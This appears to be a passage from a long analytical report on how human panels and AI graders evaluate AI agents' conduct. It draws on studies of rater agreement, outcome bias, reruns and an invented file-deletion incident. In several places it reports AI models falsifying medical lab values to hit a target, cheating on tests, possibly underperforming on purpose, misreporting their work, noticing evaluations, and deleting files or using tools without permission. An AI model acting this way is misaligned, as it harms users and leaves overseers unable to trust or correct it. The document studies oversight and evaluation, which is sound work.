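Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the text. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. One grader passed the answer because it contained nothing false. Another failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it unreliable. In another case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust using slang and emojis, and the model refused.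 One grader thought a "conscientious employee" could object in this way, while another relied on the rule that lets users have their own material transformed.

Since no people graded these answers, the figures don't show how often human evaluators would disagree. The requests were also hard by design. But the study exposed a problem for any evaluator, because some requests may have no answer that satisfies every principle. A model that assumes the user has good intentions may break a safety rule, while one that refuses may break the rule about assuming good intentions. A verdict of "non-compliant" means much less if the model had no compliant option, so evaluators should say whether it had one.

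The document can also be too easy to satisfy. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models refused. Only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, but the grader found all the answers equally compliant.

### A standard set by statute

In Britain, by contrast, Parliament chose the comparison before automated vehicles were in general use. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

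The Act became law in May 2024, but the system it creates needs detailed regulations as well as the safety principles. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilots of self-driving passenger services from spring 2026.

Someone judging an automated car has more established standards to apply than someone judging a coding agent. British law treats driving as careless if it falls below what a competent and careful driver would do. Courts have applied that test to human drivers for many years, and there is also a Highway Code. But the statutory test doesn't specify how much room a car should leave a cyclist on a wet road, so an expert would have to work that out, much as an assessor works out what good seamanship requires.

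The Act's comparison also concerns safety over many journeys. A car could have fewer accidents than careful drivers and still once make a turn that no careful driver would make. A panel that examined that turn could judge whether it was acceptable, but not whether the car met the Act's standard. Behaviour documents, by contrast, mostly describe what a model should do each time, so an evaluator can apply them to a single session.

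### Agreement among people

Several studies have measured how well human evaluators agree about AI behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested models in conversations that pressured them to lie, manipulate people or resist correction. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) had experts rate Japanese counselling sessions between an AI counsellor and a simulated client. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models support or undermine their users' wellbeing.

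| Study | Task | Human raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | Score the model's conduct in 50 conversations from 1 to 5 | 50 people with AI expertise, 5 per conversation | Alpha 0.73 |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | Score 18 counselling sessions from 1 to 5 on five scales | 15 counselling experts, 8 to 10 per session | Single-rater reliability 0.20 to 0.26 on four scales, 0.03 on the fifth |
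| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Pass or fail conversations on four named behaviours | 4 or 5 outside experts per conversation | Alpha 0.12 to 0.54; pairs agreed 44% to 73% of the time |

Alpha here is Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also works for scores on a scale.

Petrova and Burden's figure is the most encouraging, but their raters agreed much more about clear failures than about borderline conduct. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.33 points for clear failures, 0.67 for clear passes, and 1.01 for borderline conduct. The AI grader had scored 20 of the 50 conversations as clear passes or clear failures, so a panel that receives only disputed incidents would probably agree less often.

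The low figures for counselling partly reflect the opposite problem, which is that the cases were too similar. The sessions came from only three versions of the AI counsellor, and the experts found the simulated clients compliant and repetitive. When cases differ so little, most of the variation in scores comes from the raters. The scale with a reliability of 0.03 measured how well the counsellor responded to a client's arguments against changing, but these clients hardly argued, so the counsellor had few chances to show that skill.

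Eleven of the 15 experts had worked in counselling for at least ten years, so inexperience doesn't explain these results, but they had no joint training in how to use the scales. Kiuchi and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged scores on the four better scales. These figures match the Spearman-Brown formula's results for 15 raters, but a session typically had nine. For nine raters, the formula gives about 0.69 to 0.76, which is still much higher than the reliability of one expert's scores.

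Petrova and Burden also gave their raters a list of good and bad behaviours written for each conversation, while the counsellors used general scales. The lists may have helped raters agree, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. In ImpactBench, the experts had a definition of each behaviour and still often disagreed. They agreed least about whether a model had helped a student to learn step by step, which requires deciding how much help is too much. When asked whether the sample conversations properly tested the behaviour in question, outside experts said yes in only 20 of 33 assessments.

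A related study concerns research proposals, not conduct. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals for safety research. They estimated that a researcher would agree with the final choice between two proposals 77% of the time when the researchers had discussed the pair, felt strongly confident, and given scores at least two points apart out of five. Before any discussion or selection, estimated agreement was 53%.

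Discussion, combined with dropping the less confident answers, raised agreement to 68%. Each researcher's preferences were compared with those of researchers in a different discussion pair, so the gain did not come only from partners persuading each other. Hofer and colleagues found almost no such gain between pairs of doctors. The TASTE figures don't show how much of the gain came from discussion, but some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, which discussion can correct.

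### How well AI graders match people

In Petrova and Burden's study, the AI grader's scores correlated at 0.84 with the human raters' average scores. When the scores were sorted into pass, borderline and fail, the grader and the raters agreed on 70% of the conversations.

The raters and the grader agreed less about the reasons. Both marked which of the listed behaviours they had seen, and Petrova and Burden compared the two sets using F1, a measure that is 1 if the sets match completely and 0 if they have nothing in common. F1 was 0.69 for good behaviours but 0.11 for bad ones. The second figure may rest on few examples, because few of the conversations were clear failures. The researchers also suspect that unclear criteria or the rating screen contributed to the low agreement.

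Even so, the result matters to anyone who has to act on a verdict. If a person fails a model for hiding an error and the grader fails it for flattering the user, they agree on the verdict but give the developer different problems to fix.

In ImpactBench, the AI grader matched the majority of the human experts in 83.3% of the reviewed cases, with a kappa of 0.667. This isn't directly comparable with the experts' agreement with each other, which looks lower, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. If each expert independently gives the right answer 80% of the time, two of them will agree in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). A majority of five will be right about 94% of the time, so a sixth, equally accurate expert will match the majority in about 77% of cases. To show that a grader is as good as an expert, researchers would have to compare both with the same majority, leaving out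 that expert's own vote.

How well graders agree with experts also depends on the task. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 research ideas. The experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with each other and at 0.59 with those of the AI model GPT-6 Astra. But the best model that Baig and colleagues tested on TASTE's pairs of safety proposals matched the researchers' choices only 60% of the time.

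### Why agreement among AI graders is weak evidence

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents tasks in which an agent could meet its target by breaking a rule. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 had a low enough laboratory result. One model labeled the other 25 results as data entry errors and overwrote them with lower numbers.

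Four AI graders read the logs and scored each run from 0 to 5, with 3 or more meaning an intentional violation. At least three of the four agreed on whether there was an intentional violation in 96.5% of runs, and alpha was 0.81. The AI graders agreed with each other far more than the human experts above did.

This may be partly because falsifying medical records is easier to recognise than shallow counselling. But the graders were also given the same instructions, and models from different developers learn from much of the same human writing, so they could all make the same mistakes in separating intentional violations from careless ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions assume such graders can identify intentional violations, an assumption that agreement among the graders can't test.

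They did take the useful precaution of stopping each grader from scoring its own model. Including those scores would have changed the verdict in only 6 of 318 runs. This deals with favouritism but not with a mistake that all the graders make.

In the counselling study, all four AI graders rated the overall quality of the sessions higher than the experts did, by an average of 1.17 to 1.93 points on a five-point scale. The graders tended to reward polite wording, an orderly conversation and quick progress to a plan, while the experts criticised advice that came too early and a shallow response to the client's feelings. The graders shared an error, or at least a difference from the experts, so taking their median score would not have removed it.

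A single grader can also be consistent and wrong. On the scale for encouraging a client to talk about changing, each of the four graders gave similar scores when it rated a session three times, with reliabilities of 0.85 or more. But Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the sessions from the two better-instructed counsellors more than a point higher than the experts did. Claude Opus 4.8 was close to the experts on that scale but rated overall quality too highly.

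Other graders might also have produced different results. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Gupta and colleagues in which changing the grader or the pass mark substantially changed the measured rate of misbehaviour for identical answers. Domingues and colleagues suggest asking about a named behaviour, such as deception, instead of asking whether an answer is "misaligned". That question is better defined, but ImpactBench shows that experts can still disagree about a named behaviour.

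### Experts who see an AI grader's score

Many evaluators will see an AI grader's opinion as they work. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how this affects experts, using teaching videos rather than AI conduct. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten aspects of quality. They then saw an AI grader's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores.

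The researchers had changed some of the AI scores by at least two points on the five-point scale, leaving 26 planted errors that the experts could have checked against the video. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores on purpose.

The experts disagreed with the planted wrong scores 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point ones. They were somewhat better at noticing undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%). If the same were true of panels that judge AI conduct, an overly harsh grader would mislead them more often than an overly lenient one.

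Experts who missed an error usually did not copy it. They revised only 21% of their scores where the AI score was a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. Of the revisions made in response to planted errors, 17% moved towards the false score and away from the right one. But these experts had already given their own scores before they saw the AI's. Someone who sees the AI's score first has no earlier answer to defend and might follow it more often, though the study did not test this.

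The grader also caught a mistake that all 12 experts missed. The narrator of a video about cell division had put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage.

The experts agreed more with each other after seeing the AI's genuine scores (alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50). Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but the researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. The improvement was smaller, 0.05 to 0.10 points, when measured against references based only on the experts' first scores. No group scored the videos twice without seeing the AI's scores, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

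The rise in agreement is also hard to interpret because experts will agree more often whether they are correcting their mistakes or all moving towards the same AI score. A panel's agreement can independently support a grader's opinion only if the panel members record their scores before seeing that opinion.

### Does a bad outcome change the verdict on an AI?

Evaluators in these studies never saw the same conduct with different outcomes, so the results don't show whether a bad outcome made anyone judge more harshly. The graders in Li and colleagues' benchmark could see what the agent's actions had led to, because they received its full log along with the computer's responses.

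There is little evidence from elsewhere, and most of it comes from members of the public who read short stories. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues gave people scenarios in which either a person or a machine did the same thing, and concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If trained evaluators do the same, outcome bias could be a bigger problem when judging AI systems than when judging ships' officers. But a machine in a short story has no visible intentions, whereas evaluators can often read a modern AI agent's written reasoning in its log.

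People sometimes blame the human more than the machine. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked about crashes in cars that a human driver and an automated system controlled together. When both had made a mistake, people put more of the blame on the human. Both studies predate today's AI agents, and neither involved applying a behaviour document to a full record.

There seems to be even less evidence about outcome bias in AI graders, although it would be easier to test. A researcher could take the log in which an agent deletes files without asking and write two endings, one in which a backup restores the files and one in which they are lost for good. The same grader could score each version in a separate session with no memory of the other, whereas a person would remember the first version when scoring the second.

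Such a test would show whether the grader's verdict depends on the ending, but not whether human evaluators share the bias. To test people, the researcher would need separate groups, as in the experiments with doctors, including one that sees the log only up to the moment when the agent deletes the files.

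## How judging an AI differs from judging a person

The model under review, like an AI grader, can face the same situation again with no memory of the first time, which no ship's officer can do. Repeat runs and detailed logs make some of a panel's work easier than an assessor's, but most other differences between AI systems and people make the work harder.

### What a log adds

Commodore Dorey had the Kiveli's course and speed every 15 seconds, but he had to rely mainly on the chief officer's account of what he saw and thought. The log of an AI agent's session can contain every command the agent gave, every response from the computer and the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. If the model told its user it had looked for backups before deleting files, a panel can check that against the log.

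METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, describes one use of such records in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, an AI reviewed the model's written reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Written reasoning is weaker evidence than the commands, because a model may leave out something that affected its choice. But a court rarely has any record of what a person was thinking at the time.

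### Running the same moment again

Suppose a model had to free some space on a shared drive. It deleted old files without asking, and one of them was the only copy of a contract. The panel restores the session and a copy of the drive to the moment before the deletion, then runs the model from there 200 times. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| What the model did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Asked the user first | 140 |
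| Deleted files without asking, with no lasting loss | 57 |
| Deleted files without asking and destroyed the only copy of something important | 3 |

The model deleted files without asking in 60 of the 200 runs (30%), and serious harm followed 3 of those 60 deletions (5%). An assessor in court sees only one act and one outcome, and has to guess both rates. The 5% rate also gives the panel the kind of risk estimate that helped most in Kneer and Skoczen's experiments, and it doesn't depend on an expert who already knows the outcome.

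The harm rate is less reliable than the conduct rate because it rests on only three losses. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 37% for the conduct and from about 1% to 14% for the harm. Reruns can also miss rare conduct. If the model deleted files without asking once in 1,000 runs, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no such deletion in 200 runs (0.999²⁰⁰).

To measure ability, METR already runs a model six times on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If acceptable conduct varies in the same way, a single session would be a good guide to what the model does only in some situations. Six runs may be too few to identify those situations, since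 a model that deletes files without asking 30% of the time would still ask first in all six runs about 12% of the time.

A rerun may not reproduce the live conditions either. The real user might have answered a question differently from the program or person standing in for them, other people were changing the drive's contents, and the developer may have updated the model since.

The model may also recognise the copy as a test. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR's concerns included "evaluation awareness", where a model recognises that it is being tested, which could weaken assessments of how well it follows human intentions. This was a reviewer's warning and didn't measure how much the model's behaviour changed. In the file example, a model that suspects a test might ask permission more often,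 or it might delete more freely because it believes that the files aren't real. The panel could compare the reruns with similar requests in ordinary use, if the developer has kept enough logs of them.

### When the model knows more than the panel

A nautical assessor has done the kind of work the court is judging, but nobody on a panel judging an AI has worked as an AI agent. In some technical fields, the model's knowledge may also exceed that of the panel's members.

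In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update found models are still improving exponentially on tasks whose results a computer can check.

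Checking work can be much quicker than doing it, as when a program is run against automatic tests, but no such test can establish whether a shortcut was reckless. Suppose an agent spends the equivalent of three working days reorganising a company's database and turns off a safety check along the way. An evaluator may need much of that time just to understand why the agent turned it off and what could have gone wrong.

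The gap is smaller for tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

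A panel member doesn't have to be a better programmer than the model to judge whether it should have asked before deleting someone's files. But to judge whether turning off a safety check endangered customers' records, the panel will need a database specialist, and even the specialist may struggle to follow the model's work.

The size of the gap is also becoming harder to measure. METR had warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so it added longer ones for the November update. Human performance is an imperfect baseline for long tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and noted that no human had succeeded on some tasks, so METR had to estimate how long a person would take. Accounting for failed human attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changed the rate of improvement.

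When no person has completed a task, a panel has no example of careful human work to compare with the model's. Newsroom America reports that METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Judgments about whether conduct was acceptable are also hard to verify.

### No profession to supply the standard

Doctors and mariners can defend their conduct by pointing to the practice of their profession. AI agents have no settled profession with its own training and experience, so a panel can't ask what competent practitioners usually do.

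To find out what other AI models do, the panel could give five of them the same shared drive and count how many ask before deleting files. This would be better evidence of common practice than the meningitis specialists' estimates, because the panel would be counting actual conduct. But the practice of models deserves less weight than that of a profession. Mariners have learned some of their habits from accidents, and they can lose their jobs for ignoring those habits. Five models may all delete files without asking only because they learned from similar text.

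The group also changes quickly. According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. A practice that was cautious enough for agents doing one-hour tasks may not be for agents doing eight-hour ones.

The usual alternative is a human standard, such as the "conscientious employee" in OpenAI's Model Spec. The research group Epoch AI applied a similar standard to the quality of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An employer can apply such a standard because it knows what its staff do, but a panel that judges sessions from thousands of workplaces has to imagine what an employee would do.

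The panel's judgment can depend on how much the imaginary employee knows. METR recommends comparing models on its tasks with a new hire or freelance contractor, because most real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the organisation. Someone with ten years in the office might know that nobody needs the old files, but a careful contractor on their first day would have to ask. If the model had no more information than the contractor, the panel should expect it to ask too.

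Speed causes another difficulty. AI agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If a careful employee asks a manager for permission twice a day, an agent that applies the same standard at five times the speed will ask ten times a day. The manager may start approving requests without reading them, so copying the employee's habits exactly could make the agent less safe.

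### More conduct than people can read

A collision trial examines a few decisions on two ships, whereas a developer's AI agents might complete a million sessions in a month. If an evaluator needs ten minutes to read each session, reading them all would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 1,000 people working full time for that month.

METR faces a smaller version of this problem when it looks for cheating in its tests, which involve about 1,000 runs per model. AI models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then check them. The method works only as well as the flagging, because nobody checks most of the other runs.

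The effect is larger when misconduct is rare. Suppose 1,000 of the million sessions contain unacceptable conduct, and an AI grader flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

People could read the flagged sessions in about 1,800 hours, though more than nine in ten would be acceptable. They would never see the other 100 bad sessions, which weren't flagged, and a random sample of 300 unflagged sessions would have only about a 3% chance of including any of them. Users won't report a missing file if they never notice it. A court has less trouble finding its cases because a collision is hard to miss and the owners have a reason to sue.

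### Blame for one act or fitness for use

The judge in the Kiveli case had to divide the liability for one collision, but he didn't have to decide whether the chief officer should stand another watch. After an incident with an AI system, the more urgent question is often whether a model that tends to act this way should remain in use. Evidence that matters a great deal for dividing liability can hardly matter for that decision, and vice versa.

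| What the panel learns | Was this deletion acceptable? | Should the model be in use? |
|---|---|---|
| A backup saved the files | Irrelevant, unless the model knew about the backup | Matters if other users have backups too |
| The model does this in 30% of reruns | Doesn't change what happened in this session | Matters a great deal |
| The user had said "delete anything old" | May excuse the model | Matters little unless many users say this |
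| The developer has since fixed the fault | Irrelevant | Matters a great deal |

When there is a full log, one bad outcome adds little to a judgment of the act, for the same reasons as in a well-recorded collision. Outcomes matter more in deciding whether a model should be in use, but that decision depends on how often harm occurs across sessions and how serious it is. If users make a million requests like the one in the example each year, the invented rates imply 300,000 deletions without permission and 15,000 serious losses. Because anywhere from 1% to 14% of those deletions could cause serious loss, the number of losses could be between 3,000 and 42,000. A developer deciding whether to withdraw the model would need a better estimate than three losses can provide.

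The two questions can also have opposite answers. In *Roe v Minister of Health*, the hospital was not negligent in 1947, but it would have been wrong to keep storing ampoules in phenol once doctors understood the danger. A panel could likewise excuse a model that had no access to information about a danger and still advise against using the model. The panel could also condemn an act but find it so rare and minor that withdrawing the model would do more harm than good.

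OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was purely about fitness for use, since the public had not yet received the model. According to a Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. These tendencies emerged in testing, and OpenAI did not need to show that any particular act had caused harm.

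### The developer in several roles

In the Kiveli case, the shipowners were the parties, court rules required them to disclose their electronic records, and an independent judge decided the case. OpenAI filled nearly all of these roles for GPT-6.1 Astra. It built the model and wrote the Model Spec, its researchers ran the internal tests, and it decided whether the results were good enough.

The decision went against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest. OpenAI had planned to launch the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, and Zeff reports that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. A company is more believable when it rejects its own product on safety grounds than when it approves it. But outsiders can't judge from one refusal how strict the company's standard is, or whether it would apply the same standard to a model it needed more. To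 check this, they would need to see the test results for models the company did release.

A developer's decision about whether to release a model also does not settle how it uses the model internally. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain said OpenAI wanted to develop its models safely whether it keeps them inside the company or releases them. Outsiders have even less chance of learning about an incident when only the company's staff use the model.

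In 2026, Anthropic gave an outside reviewer, METR, unusually good access but kept control over what the public could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free in the work.

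Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the risk METR was studying. But the same information is also commercially valuable, and a reader who can't see it can't tell how much each consideration influenced the redactions.

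METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and to publish its highest-level conclusions. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't check whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. Readers of METR's assessment can see the expert's conclusions but not much of the evidence, whereas the parties under the English practice that ended in 2004 saw the evidence but not the assessor's advice.

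The assessment concerned the pace of research, not the conduct of one model, but a panel that asked for session logs could face the same restrictions. Outsiders have also examined conduct, as in METR's brief published investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

An outside reviewer can also disagree with the developer in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a survey Anthropic had relied on. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.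 These reviews press a developer to justify its decisions, but they don't bind it as a court's judgment would.

METR could make these criticisms only because Anthropic had agreed to show it private material. An assessor is in a stronger position because the court appoints them and can order the parties to disclose their records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a condition of getting a report, though he would have preferred fewer. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company. Congress could then read the full evidence and, if it kept the material confidential, avoid revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

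## A procedure for a panel that judges AI conduct

The findings on courts, experts and AI evaluators suggest an eight-step procedure for judging a serious incident. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and most of the evidence for its parts comes from medicine, forensic science and the courts.

| Step | Finding behind it | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The decision-maker writes separate questions on fact, expected practice and the verdict | Rewording one question in the Ever Smart case moved the answer from 18 minutes to 15 | Inferred from court cases |
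| 2. A group that has not seen the incident states the standard | The Eleftheria's assessors chose their figures after the collision | Inferred |
| 3. Nine evaluators read the record up to the key act, mixed with sessions that ended well, and answer alone with reasons | Doctors judged the same care differently when they knew the outcome | Hiding the outcome: tested on doctors. Mixing in other sessions: inferred |
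| 4. They learn the outcome and answer again, and both answers are kept | Later information changes experts' answers | Tested as a way to measure the change, not as a way to improve verdicts |
| 5. The panel reports its agreement and spread | Hawaii's patients returned to hospital more often when evaluators had disagreed | One small study of real cases |
| 6. The developer and the harmed party reply | Parties corrected a course figure in the Kiveli case | Used in court, but no experiment |
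| 7. The decision-maker gives reasons for following or rejecting the advice | Baker's reasons in the Belpareil case exposed errors in the assessors' answer | Used in court, but no experiment |
| 8. The decision-maker publishes any new standard | Mariners got a short summary of the Ever Smart ruling | Inferred |

### An invented incident

In this invented example, a company stores files for other businesses and uses an AI agent to look after its server. At 14:02 an employee tells the agent to free 200 gigabytes by removing duplicates before the end of the day. The agent finds 3,100 files in one folder whose names and sizes match those of 3,100 files in another. It picks 50 pairs at random and compares their contents, which takes 20 seconds, and all 50 match. At 14:31 it permanently deletes one file from each of the 3,100 pairs without asking anyone.

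Forty of the deleted files were not duplicates but drawings that an architects' practice had revised without changing the file sizes. The storage company kept no backup, so the architects spend £60,000 redrawing them. They complain to a regulator, where one official acts as the decision-maker.

Real agents have done similar damage. A coding agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled Windows junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place also appear in another (SC Media UK, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*). Another agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*).

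### Questions and a standard before anyone opens the log

The official starts by writing three questions:

- Fact: what had the agent checked by 14:31, and what more could it have checked in the time it had?
- Expected practice: what is the smallest number of pairs it could acceptably have compared before deleting the files permanently?
- Verdict: did its conduct fall below the standard?

The evaluators only advise on the verdict. The official decides it, along with who should pay and whether the agent should stay in use.

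Questions about the agent alone would leave out the people responsible for it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise a United Nations panel for treating a breach by OpenAI's agents mainly as a fault in the model rather than in the company's oversight. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to aviation, where investigators almost always study the organisational decisions behind a technical failure. The official therefore also asks why the storage company had no backup and why the developer let the agent delete files permanently. The official must wait to ask these questions until the evaluators know the outcome, because asking about a missing backup would reveal that something was lost.

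Five people who know nothing about the incident then set the standard. Three are system administrators, one builds agents for another developer, and one runs a business that stores its files with an outside provider. They receive the developer's behaviour document and set standards for removing duplicates, changing passwords and sending invoices, but they can't tell which of the three tasks went wrong.

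They write that an agent deleting duplicates must check the contents of the files, not just their names and sizes, thoroughly enough that a careful administrator would expect no loss. Otherwise it must ask first or keep the files recoverable. Four of the five accept this wording. The fifth wants to ban permanent deletion, and the official records the dissent.

The lost drawings can't have influenced this standard, but "thoroughly enough" is about as vague as "good seamanship". The group didn't say whether a sample of 50 would be enough, because nobody knew that sampling would matter, and asking about it would have given them a hint.

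### Nine evaluators and six sessions

A case manager prepares the record and gives no opinion on the conduct. The role comes from forensic psychology. *Bias is persistent*, by the psychologists Verena Oberlader and Bruno Verschuere, describes a case manager who gives assessors the most relevant information first and holds back the rest. Here the case manager shows the nine evaluators the log up to the delete command at 14:31, but not the server's response or anything later.

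It is safer for the case manager to supply the whole log up to a point set by a fixed rule, such as the first irreversible command, than to select entries from it. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* warns that a committee that doesn't know which treatment a patient received can still be misled by a summary from someone who does. A case manager who knows about the drawings might likewise pick out the log entries that make the agent look careless. The case manager should also mark gaps in the log rather than fill them, since someone who knows the ending may fill them in to match it.

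The log alone may not be enough. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and the companies using their agents also keep system documentation and information about the agents' tools. Without these records, an evaluator might not know whether this delete command bypassed the recycle bin.

The evaluators also read five sessions in which the same model cleared storage and nobody lost anything. Incidents that reach a panel usually ended badly, and people tend to choose them for that reason. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 212 people to read about three hospital incidents with different outcomes and rate how important it was to investigate. The average rating rose from 4.09 out of 5 when the patient suffered little or no harm to 4.73 when the patient died.

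Papers in other fields have suggested similar mixtures. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* recommends that surgeons review good outcomes as well as complications. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes evidence line-ups, in which a forensic examiner has to match a crime-scene sample to the right reference sample among several wrong ones.

Each evaluator answers alone and in writing. If one evaluator's reliability is only 0.25, the average of nine has a reliability of 0.75. In this example, the panel finds:

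| What the agent did before deleting | What happened | Breach, before knowing the outcome | Breach, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared 50 of 3,100 pairs (the incident) | 40 drawings lost | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Compared 60 of 2,500 pairs | No loss | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Compared every pair | No loss | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Asked the user | No loss | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Moved the files to a recoverable folder without comparing contents | No loss | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
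| Compared names only | No loss | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

### Why both answers are kept

Forensic examiners already use a version of this two-stage method, called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner describes a fingerprint from a crime scene before seeing the suspect's print, then documents any later change to that description. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this order after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer.

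In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) show how much a first answer can reveal. They sent four cases of death from a single gunshot wound to members of an American professional body for medical examiners, and 252 people responded. In one case, 33 people saw only the autopsy photographs at first, and 20 of them said homicide and none said suicide. They then read a background story that suggested suicide. Of the 31 who answered again, 19 said suicide and two said homicide. The shift was visible because participants couldn't change their first answers.

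Seeing the photographs before the story did not protect people's final answers from the story's influence. Across the four cases, 68% of final answers were suicide when the suicide story came after the photographs, compared with 45% when it came before them. With the homicide story, 80% were homicide when the story came last and 59% when it came first. Whatever people saw last seems to have had more influence, although many participants skipped questions.

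Oberlader and Verschuere found no benefit from the order either. They asked 308 lay people to judge an offender's risk of reoffending, and irrelevant information biased them just as much when they saw it after completing a standard risk assessment as when they saw it before. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), they respond to critics who say irrelevant information should be left out altogether, not just shown later. They also say researchers still need to test the practice of documenting changes of opinion.

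An evaluator's second answer should therefore never replace the first. Its main use is to reveal facts in the log that the evaluator missed.

### What a shift from four to seven shows

The locked answers show that three evaluators changed their minds about the incident, all towards finding a breach. If changes in either direction were equally likely, three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the outcome influenced the panel.

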